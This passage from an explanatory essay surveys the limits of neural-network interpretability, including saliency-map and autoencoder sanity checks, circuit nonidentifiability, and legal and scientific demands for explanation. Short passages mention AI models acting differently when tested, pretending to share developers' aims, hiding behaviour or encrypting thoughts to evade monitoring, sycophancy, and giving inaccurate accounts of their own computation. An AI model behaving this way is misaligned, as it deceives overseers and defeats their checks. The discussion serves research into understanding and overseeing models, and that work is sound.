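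Some transistors also switched on at a rate that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Jonas and Kording show five of them, none of which was directly involved in setting the brightness. Labeling a neuron by the inputs that activate it may likewise not show what the neuron does.

Other methods found things that were true but not very helpful. One traced influences between regions of the chip. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method summarised all the transistors' activity as six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but knowing about the clock does little to explain how the chip runs a program.

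Engineers designed the chip in modules, yet these methods still failed to find its parts. A similar failure on a neural network is therefore weak evidence that the network has no parts. But nobody designed a trained network in modules, so the study doesn't show that networks have such parts either.

Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more if they could have isolated one computation at a time, or had known to look for adders. Nanda and colleagues had both advantages when they explained how a network performs modular addition, because their network did only that task and they had a mathematical tool suited to it.

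### Heatmaps that ignore the network

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's answer. The simplest kind measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the map is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so different weights give a different map.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the saliency maps people use to explain real networks depend on what those networks have learned. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, until nothing it had learned was left. Simple gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed, but the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same throughout.

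Guided Backpropagation maps still highlighted sensible-looking parts of handwritten digits when the networks had been trained on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise.

People had trusted such maps partly because they outlined the object in the picture, but a simple edge detector, which needs no training, produces similar outlines. Another method multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. If a digit is on a background of zeros, the product is zero throughout the background, whatever the weights are. The map therefore shows the digit's shape even for a random network, although the positive and negative values get scrambled.

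*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome of these tests depends on the task. When an image contains only one object, good and bad maps may both highlight it. The paper used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't justify trusting a map because it looks right.

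### Features in random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a few features from a long list. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and copies of them with random weights. For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features, then used the descriptions to judge which words would activate them.

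In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores dropped to roughly chance only in a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared.

Features in a random network can have accurate labels because the network still treats each word consistently. One such feature was active for the word "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". Labeling the feature as a detector of this word would be correct, even though the network hasn't learned anything about religion.

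In the later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words than in the random models, and some of these broader features still had accurate labels. The average score didn't show this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They also cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders found much more structure in trained networks than in random ones.

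Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, partly randomised the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. They gave the features random directions and let training turn each one by at most about 37 degrees. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well a language model could describe their features, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of editing single facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan, they scored 0.73 and ordinary ones scored 0.72.

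The comparison is less damning than it looks, because an autoencoder can still learn a good deal when its directions can turn by 37 degrees. When the directions couldn't move at all, the fact-editing score fell to around 0.6 for one type of autoencoder. Another type reproduced only 0.58 of the variation in the activations, down from 0.85. Learning therefore does improve the standard scores, but not by much.

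Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They encoded 3,200 features in lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the data but found almost none of the features, and one of these three found only 3. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of the largest features for each input, found 99.9% of the features.

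When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the fourth type found only 43% of the features. The other three did slightly better than before but still found only 7–9%. Nearly all the features that any of the four found were common. The data was built from separate features, so these failures were due entirely to the tools.

### A neuron that changed its meaning

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that a label can also depend on which texts the analyst uses. BERT is an older language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated BERT's neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events, or to sentences that start with a date. In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of pockets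 and briefcases.

The researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections of text, without knowing whether a set was random. The table shows how often both annotators found a pattern.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|
| They activated a certain neuron most | 80% |
| They were furthest along a random direction | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

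The neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections. The random directions looked as meaningful as the neurons did, which is the most informative result.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each collection of text occupies its own region of activation space. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close to one another, and so to have something in common. In a different collection, other sentences are furthest along the same direction. The researchers also found evidence that some directions keep their meaning throughout the space.

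This result doesn't transfer directly to Cammarata's audits. Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the 768 entries in the list that BERT uses to represent a whole sentence. Cammarata studied the neurons inside the feed-forward layers, where there is more reason to expect single neurons to have a role. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests also reducing the risk by studying neurons that make one particular next word more likely and using examples from varied kinds of text. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

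### More explanations than anyone wants

New data can rule out some explanations, but several may remain even after researchers test every possible input. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in one small exclusive-or network. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different algorithms for exclusive-or and looking for places in the network where the algorithms' intermediate steps might be. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

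The problem got worse in larger networks. Widening the two hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, a search of only the last few small layers still found 3,209 circuits.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because a circuit with one superfluous connection counts as a separate circuit. Spare capacity also seems to increase the number of explanations. When the researchers trained a network of fixed size to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell with each added function, up to four. A language model uses its neurons for many tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations for each behaviour, but nobody can count them to check.

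### Matching any algorithm to any network

Checking whether a network follows a proposed algorithm requires a translation between the two. Researchers often use an invertible map, φ, which turns a layer's activations into a new set of coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to a variable in the algorithm, then carry out a more general kind of activation patching:

1. Run the network on two inputs and apply φ to the activations from both runs.
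2. In the first run, replace the coordinates for the variable with those from the second run.
3. Apply φ in reverse to get ordinary activations, and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

The share of swaps that give the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, partly because they assume that networks represent variables as directions or flat subspaces. (The circles that models use for addition fit this assumption, because each circle lies in a plane.)

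The restriction matters because a more powerful map can itself perform the computation that the analyst attributes to the network. Suppose a network computes the exclusive-or of two inputs, x₁ and x₂. No rotation of the inputs can produce a coordinate that gives the answer, because a single weighted sum can't compute exclusive-or. But a nonlinear map could keep x₁ and replace x₂ with "x₁ exclusive-or x₂". This map is invertible on the four possible inputs, since applying it twice brings back x₂. An analyst who used it would find the answer in the inputs before any neuron had processed them.

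Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version of this worry in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If φ can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that does the task. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has activations that lead to it. φ can then in effect identify the input from its activations, look up what the algorithm would output, and supply activations that make the network produce that output.

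The theorem does not apply to the hand-built exclusive-or network because (0,1) and (1,0) produce the same hidden activations. No map can recover the first input from those activations, so we can rule out any algorithm that would need to store it there. We can rarely do this for large models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly gives different inputs different hidden activations, if we ignore rounding.

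One experiment used the task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small, completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the sentence repeated the first name or the second. With a complicated enough map, the algorithm matched untrained language models of every size tested with 100% accuracy. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task.

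Despite the perfect matches, the map's accuracy was low when the researchers fitted it on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. The map had apparently memorised facts about particular names. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data and use it on new inputs. Testing on new inputs is therefore a good defence against this problem, and it doesn't require researchers to assume linearity.

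The linear assumption has decent support in language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a nonlinear representation of a variable. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use nonlinear ones, so analysts can't take linearity for granted. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear results because those results follow the model's progress, but they admit they can't justify this intuition formally.

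### Stricter tests

Researchers can compare each explanation with suitable alternatives before accepting it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* does this with statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains anything unnecessary. The paper tested six published circuits and found that, for two of them, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well the circuit matched the model. A circuit with unnecessary connections may still be basically right, but its diagram would mislead someone who assumed that every connection mattered.

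Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced a stricter kind of intervention, causal scrubbing, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. An explanation of a network implies that certain activations are interchangeable. If a neuron only registers whether a sentence is a question, its activation on one question should work just as well on another. Researchers make all the swaps the explanation allows, replace the activations of supposedly irrelevant parts with ones from random inputs, and measure how much of the network's performance remains.

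If the first neuron in the exclusive-or network only checks for "at least one input on", swapping its values for (0,1) and (1,1) should not change the network's output. The patching experiment made this swap and ruled the claim out. If the neuron instead counts how many inputs are on, the only swaps allowed are between (0,1) and (1,0), and these change nothing. Chan and colleagues developed this method, causal scrubbing, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, which used it to refine an explanation of how a small language model continues repeated patterns.

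A good score on causal scrubbing supports an explanation only if the explanation was specific enough to fail. A vague explanation allows very few swaps. For example, "the output depends on both inputs somehow" allows no swaps between different inputs and therefore passes perfectly.

### When several explanations are true

Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but give the same predictions. Descriptions of a network at different levels, such as Marr's, can all be true at once.

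That answer doesn't cover every case Méloux and colleagues found, because they looked for explanations at the same level that disagree about what a neuron computes or where a step happens. If two such explanations predict different results for some intervention, researchers can run that intervention and reject at least one of them. If they predict the same result for every intervention anyone cares about, choosing between them makes no practical difference. Researchers go wrong when they stop after a few tests and assume that the explanation they have is the only one left.

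### Weak methods or holistic networks

The controls cast more doubt on particular claims of success than on the idea that networks can be explained. Some tools find meaning even in random networks or random directions, so a published label or circuit deserves less confidence if nobody has tried the same analysis on something that should fail. The explanation of modular addition holds up well by this standard. Researchers could check it on every possible input, so new data can't overturn it, and it correctly predicted which frequencies they could delete without harming performance. The automated labels for neurons in large language models are more open to doubt, and would be easier to judge if researchers also scored the same labelling procedure on a randomised copy of the model.

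These results give holists little support. Thechip and the artificial features had separate parts that the tools missed, and the parts of the tiny logic networks had too many possible roles rather than too few. Better evidence for holism would come from a method that reliably finds the parts of systems whose workings are known, including networks trained by gradient descent, and then finds none in another trained network. The autoencoders are far from providing that evidence, since they missed most of the artificial features.

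## What the findings imply for the demand to explain

Explanations of trained networks are hard to find and easy to get wrong, so requiring one from everyone who builds an AI system would be a heavy burden. Some people think builders should accept that burden, because nobody can rely on a system without knowing why it works. Others reply that doctors and engineers have always used things they couldn't explain. Depending on the version of the demand, a builder might have to explain why a training method succeeds, how the finished network gets its answers, or why it rejected one person's loan application.

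### Alchemy and the steam engine

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won an award for an influential older paper at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he was criticizing the field's growing reliance on tricks that worked well but that people understood very poorly. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi thought this was fine for photo-sharing services but AI had become too important to develop in such a slapdash way.

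Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. Theorists prefer simple phenomena, he said, and take up a complicated one only once it becomes useful. LeCun also thought that insisting on theory had already done harm. Researchers abandoned neural networks for over ten years, partly because nobody could guarantee that training would converge, even though it worked in practice.

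LeCun's history is fair, but theory did eventually arrive in every case he cites, and engineers were glad to have it. Rahimi and Recht (2017) also explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that they weren't asking the field to slow down, and that they wanted simple, controlled experiments more than theorems.

One of their examples was a training run that broke after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague later found the cause. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, has a setting β that is normally 0.999, and the new rounding turned it into 1. At step t, Adam divides by

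1 − βᵗ

which is zero when β is 1. Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was an ordinary bug. They stood by two other examples, in which adding up the same numbers in a different order led gradient descent to a very different solution.

The two sides disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. Both wanted more understanding, and neither wanted to ban methods that nobody could explain. They argued mostly about training techniques, and work in learning mechanics has since answered some of their questions, such as how to choose a learning rate. But even a complete theory of training might not explain how a particular network recognises a pedestrian.

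Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that medicine and neuroscience also work with incomplete theories, yet nobody calls them alchemy. Nguyen argues that deep learning differs partly because researchers often don't know where to look for an explanation, which could be in single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training procedure or the data. For example, researchers still disagree about whether the image generators rely on small patches because of the network's layout or because of the training images.

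### Debuggers and fixes that fail

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao gives two practical reasons for wanting to understand the trained network itself. The first is that understanding makes it easier to find what has gone wrong. A programmer can look for a bug by making the program print a few values at a time, but this takes many experiments and can mislead. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state as it runs, often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks AI needs a similar tool for questions that a model's behaviour can't settle, such as whether the model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

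Gao's second reason is that future models will probably be very different from today's. People sometimes repair software by switching settings on and off until it works again, but then they don't know when it will break again. Someone who knows why a fix works is more likely to know which changes will undo it.

There is some evidence for both. Anthropic had to change Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to find out that the model behaved worse when it was less able to recognise a test. The bracket-counting circuit let researchers predict that a small model would fail on long nested lists. But the first finding needed only one direction in the model's activations, and the second came from a model designed to be readable. OpenAI also dealt with GPT-4o's sycophancy without tracing a circuit. Partial understanding has been useful, but nobody has yet shown what full understanding would add for a large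 model.

One commenter on Gao's essay argues that understanding the cause of a model's bad behaviour would help a good deal, because developers could correct the cause directly. If they instead find a signal of the behaviour inside the model and train the model to reduce that signal, it may learn to hide the behaviour rather than stop it. Another commenter warns that an AI might, in the worst case, encrypt its thoughts. Cryptography makes this possible in principle, but none of the networks researchers have taken apart so far seem to hide their methods this way.

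*Why does gradient descent matter?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that engineers who don't understand an AI have much less ability to shape it. When they train it to do something new, they get whatever mostly working solution the optimiser finds. That is roughly what happened with modular addition, where nobody chose the clock or the pizza method. But engineers still have some control. By looking inside networks, researchers learned that changing a network's attention can push it from one method to the other, and that the length of the input can determine whether a network predicts orbits in Kepler's way or Newton's.

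### Chapman's dishwasher

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, makes a more sweeping criticism in *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, an essay on the website Meaningness. He imagines a 1950s television advertisement that shows a pile of dirty dishes, then the same dishes clean, thanks to a "fully automatic dishwasher". Someone who had never seen a dishwasher might picture a robot with two arms and expect it to make the bed as well. A dishwasher gets glasses cleaner than a person can, but it is a box that sprays hot water, so its success with dishes is no evidence that it can make a bed.

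There is good evidence that we can't judge how far a system's abilities extend without knowing how it works. A classifier that appeared to recognise horses was partly relying on a tag in the images, and a network that predicted orbits almost perfectly produced nonsense when researchers trained it further to predict forces.

In the same essay, Chapman writes an imaginary conversation between a neural network researcher and a critic. The researcher says that trying to find out why networks work is probably hopeless, because brains are holistic and nobody can understand them analytically. The critic answers that people have analysed specific networks and found that they "do something boring", equivalent to regression or to k-nearest-neighbours (kNN), a method that finds the stored examples most similar to a new case and uses their answers. Chapman admits that the conversation may be a comic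 exaggeration.

Later work partly supports the critic. A layer of linear attention can learn to do regression, one gradient step at a time. The formula for image generators averages the training patches that most resemble the noisy image, which is close to kNN. But the clock method and the Sokoban network's search are neither regression nor kNN, and a boring method isn't a defect if it does the job.

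Chapman also suggests that translation by neural network might be "storing n-gram pairs in a lookup table", where an n-gram is a run of n words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ possible runs of five words, so no table could hold them all. A network that translates new sentences must at least combine shorter entries, and how it combines them is what needs explaining.

*Artificial Neurons Considered Harmful, Part 2* (Arnold and Chapman, 2024), an episode of a podcast based on Chapman's writing, calls neural networks poorly understood and "unfixably unreliable". Large models are still mostly poorly understood, but "unfixably unreliable" is too strong. Nguyen describes several things that have made language models more reliable, including further training on human preferences, though models still make things up and people can still trick them into ignoring their safety training.

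Chapman's remedy is better engineering. Fluidity's *Do AI As Engineering Instead* (2024), another episode of the podcast, argues that AI practice isn't engineering because it doesn't rest on scientific understanding, and that enforcing engineering norms could make systems considerably safer. According to Fluidity, the most important thing to understand for safety is the algorithm a system follows on a relevant task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for almost exactly this, and the episode links to the analysis of modular addition.

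### Replacing a network with its method

If analysis shows that a network uses a simple method, people could replace the network with that method. Chapman calls a neural network "a sadly expensive and unreliable way of implementing a lookup table", but doesn't quite propose replacing it. Whether the replacement makes sense depends on which kind of simple method the analysts found.

A short algorithm is usually better than a network that does the same task. One line of code can replace a network trained to find the remainder after dividing a + b by 113, and it never makes a mistake. But people knew that line before the training started. Chapman concedes that stating a problem exactly and showing that a solution is correct is ordinary computer science, and that nobody can state the problem of translation exactly.

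Language models already make some replacements of this kind. As Nguyen notes, they can pass part of a task to an outside program, so the answer is as reliable as that program. A model with a calculator doesn't need its own circles for addition, but it still has to work out when to use the calculator and what to enter, which no short program can do for it.

Builders gain less from replacing a network with a large collection of rules. The formula for image generators has to search the whole training set for every pixel, and it only approximates the network's pictures. BagNet, the classifier that adds up votes from small patches, is 2.5 percentage points less accurate than VGG-16. If the network's method is a shortcut, such as looking for a tag in the corner, builders should repair the system rather than copy it.

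Replacement works best when the data is a table of facts about people or equipment. In Scallan's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin describes trying to find weak points in New York's power grid for the utility Con Edison. The records were messy, and some went back to the 1880s. A black-box method suggested repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to very simple models, the engineers could read them and point out mistakes in the models and the data, and accuracy rose well above the black box's.

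Rudin's explanation is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. This is the Rashomon effect, named after a Japanese film, and the Rashomon set is the collection of all the good models. One way to define it is

Rashomon set = all models with loss ≤ (lowest possible loss) + ε

where ε is the loss we are willing to give up. If the set is large, it probably contains a simple model. It may also contain models that ignore a factor another model relies on, so finding that a factor matters to one model doesn't show that it matters in general.

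Noise tends to make the set larger. Suppose one model would be right 95% of the time and a simpler one 90%, but chance events reverse a share q of the outcomes. A model with a true accuracy of a then scores

q + (1 − 2q) · a

If q is 0.3, the scores are 68% and 66%. For the gap to be twice its standard error, each model needs about 220 test cases without the noise and about 4,400 with it. A complex model trained on such data may also learn some of the noise and lose the rest of its lead. Rudin and colleagues have proved, under quite general conditions, that simple models can match complex ones when the data is noisy. Rudin lists loans, criminal risk and many healthcare problems as cases where this happens.

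Nobody seems to have shown the same for ordinary photographs or text. The nearest result in vision is probably *This Looks Like That* (2019), by Rudin and others, whose model recognises bird species by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. It is about as accurate as a comparable standard network, but it still uses a deep network to make the comparisons, so it has the same gap as BagNet. The readable language models that Gao and colleagues trained need far more computing power than ordinary ones. Noise helps simple models less in these areas, because people agree about what most photographs show, and language models train on so much text that even small differences between models become visible. Hinton's doubt that simple rules could recognise pedestrians therefore still stands when it comes to replacing networks.

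*Constructability AI safety via pull request* suggests having language models write plain code that does what a future language model does, taking the network apart step by step with a great deal of human guidance. This is only a proposal. The code would also have to be readable, and a billion lines might not be much easier to understand than a billion weights.

Even a simple model that can successfully replace the original network doesn't explain it. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of cases. The simple model's reasons explain only its own decisions, so they help only if people use that model to make the decisions.

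### Medicines, judges and tests

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors trust such drugs because they have been tested in careful trials. London also argued that medical theories have often been wrong, so demanding explanations can lead doctors to favour a treatment with a convincing explanation over one that works.

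The same could easily happen with AI. Some popular heatmaps hardly change when researchers randomise the network, and Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had actually added the numbers another way. A builder could hand over either as an explanation. A rule that demands explanations but doesn't require anyone to test them may produce explanations that are merely plausible.

Medicine is an imperfect comparison, though. A trial is informative because the drug stays the same and later patients resemble those who took part. But developers often replace their models, and users keep finding new things to ask. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

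Still, many builders rely on testing alone. Nguyen says that in established fields such as aeronautics, testing works alongside a theory of how the machine behaves, whereas in AI it takes the place of one. Statistics show how far that can go. If a system passes n independent random tests without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is reasonably consistent with this satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

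Ten thousand perfect results therefore leave room for a failure rate of 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses. And this holds only if the later uses are like the tests. Nguyen gives several reasons why they may not be:

- The training data may have included the test questions.
- A network may have learned a shortcut. Image classifiers recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach.
- Once developers optimise for a score, the score can rise without the ability behind it.

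Testing is good enough when failures do little harm and new cases look like old ones, as with photo-sharing, but not for rare disasters or for a model that may act differently when it isn't being tested.

Explanations have a similar weakness, because people also check them on a limited set of inputs. A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay wondered whether each small region of inputs might have its own explanation, with no single one that covers them all. But an explanation can help testers choose which inputs to try. For example, they would have little reason to paste the tag from a horse picture onto a picture of a Ferrari unless they suspected that the classifier relied on the tag.

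In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and three colleagues argue that it is a double standard to demand more from algorithms than the kind of reasons we accept from one another. Nobody inspects a judge's neurons, and the reasons people give for their own decisions are often not the real causes.

This is a good argument against requiring a complete account of a system's mechanism before anyone may use it, but a less convincing one for treating judges and networks alike. People have long experience of how other people think and where they go wrong, and Nguyen notes that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires don't transfer readily to AI. A flaw in a model also affects every copy of it, whereas a flaw in a judge affects one courtroom. Networks are much easier to examine than judges, so it is reasonable to expect fuller explanations of them.

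### What the law asks for

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, points out that the law requires some decisions to be explainable. The best-known new rule is Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and an organisation based it on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that score people for credit or rank job applicants. Anyone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that help run critical infrastructure are exempt.

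The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *The National Law Review* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the kinds of system that Article 86 covers. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from those duties, so someone may try to use it sooner, but its practical value before then is doubtful.

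This right doesn't require a circuit diagram of the network. The duty falls on the organisation that makes the decision, such as a bank, which may have bought the system and never seen its weights. The bank could say that the system produced a score, that an employee rejected applications below a certain score, and that high debts and a short credit history counted most. That would help an applicant decide whether to appeal, whereas a full account of how the network computed the score probably wouldn't.

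In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of an older data protection law. A phone company had refused someone a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that it could be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result, but that handing over a complicated formula would not be.

Therefore, even if holism were true, it would not rule out what the law requires. Anyone who can run a network can find out how its output changes with its input. The difficulty is making sure that the stated reasons are the real ones. For credit decisions, a simple model may be the best answer, because people can read its reasons directly from it. Rudin's results suggest that banks would often lose little accuracy by using one.

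### Solutions that physicists can't follow

Unlike a bank, which wants good decisions, scientists want to understand the world, so for them a correct answer is incomplete without an explanation. Amodei notes that AI has become better at predicting DNA and protein sequence data, but that people often can't understand the patterns it predicts. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, an article in *Nature*, warns of a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less".

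Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to soon find solutions that no physicist can follow, and calls this a "dystopia of future science". Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Krenn considers this prospect unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But Krenn also thinks that tools, perhaps including AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

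Understanding a network may not be enough to understand what it predicts. The orbit network predicted the motion of planets very accurately without Newton's law, so a perfect account of its method might have taught physicists nothing new about gravity. A second network could also fit the same observations by a different method (the Rashomon effect), so scientists would still have to find out which method, if any, corresponds to something in nature.

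Chess is a more encouraging case. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people might not know. They searched its activations for directions associated with its choice of moves, and kept only those that occurred in its games but seemed to be missing from human games. To check whether a concept could be taught, they then trained another network on positions that illustrated it.

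Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to some of them, and then tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones. According to Newsroom America, their comments suggested some explicit grasp of the ideas behind the moves, though it is hard to judge how complete it was. Four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with this type of puzzle.

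The researchers taught the concepts through examples because many of the concepts had no name. A grandmaster can use such a concept in a game without being able to put it into words. Physicists would probably find this less satisfying, because they have to explain their methods to colleagues and physics has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle.
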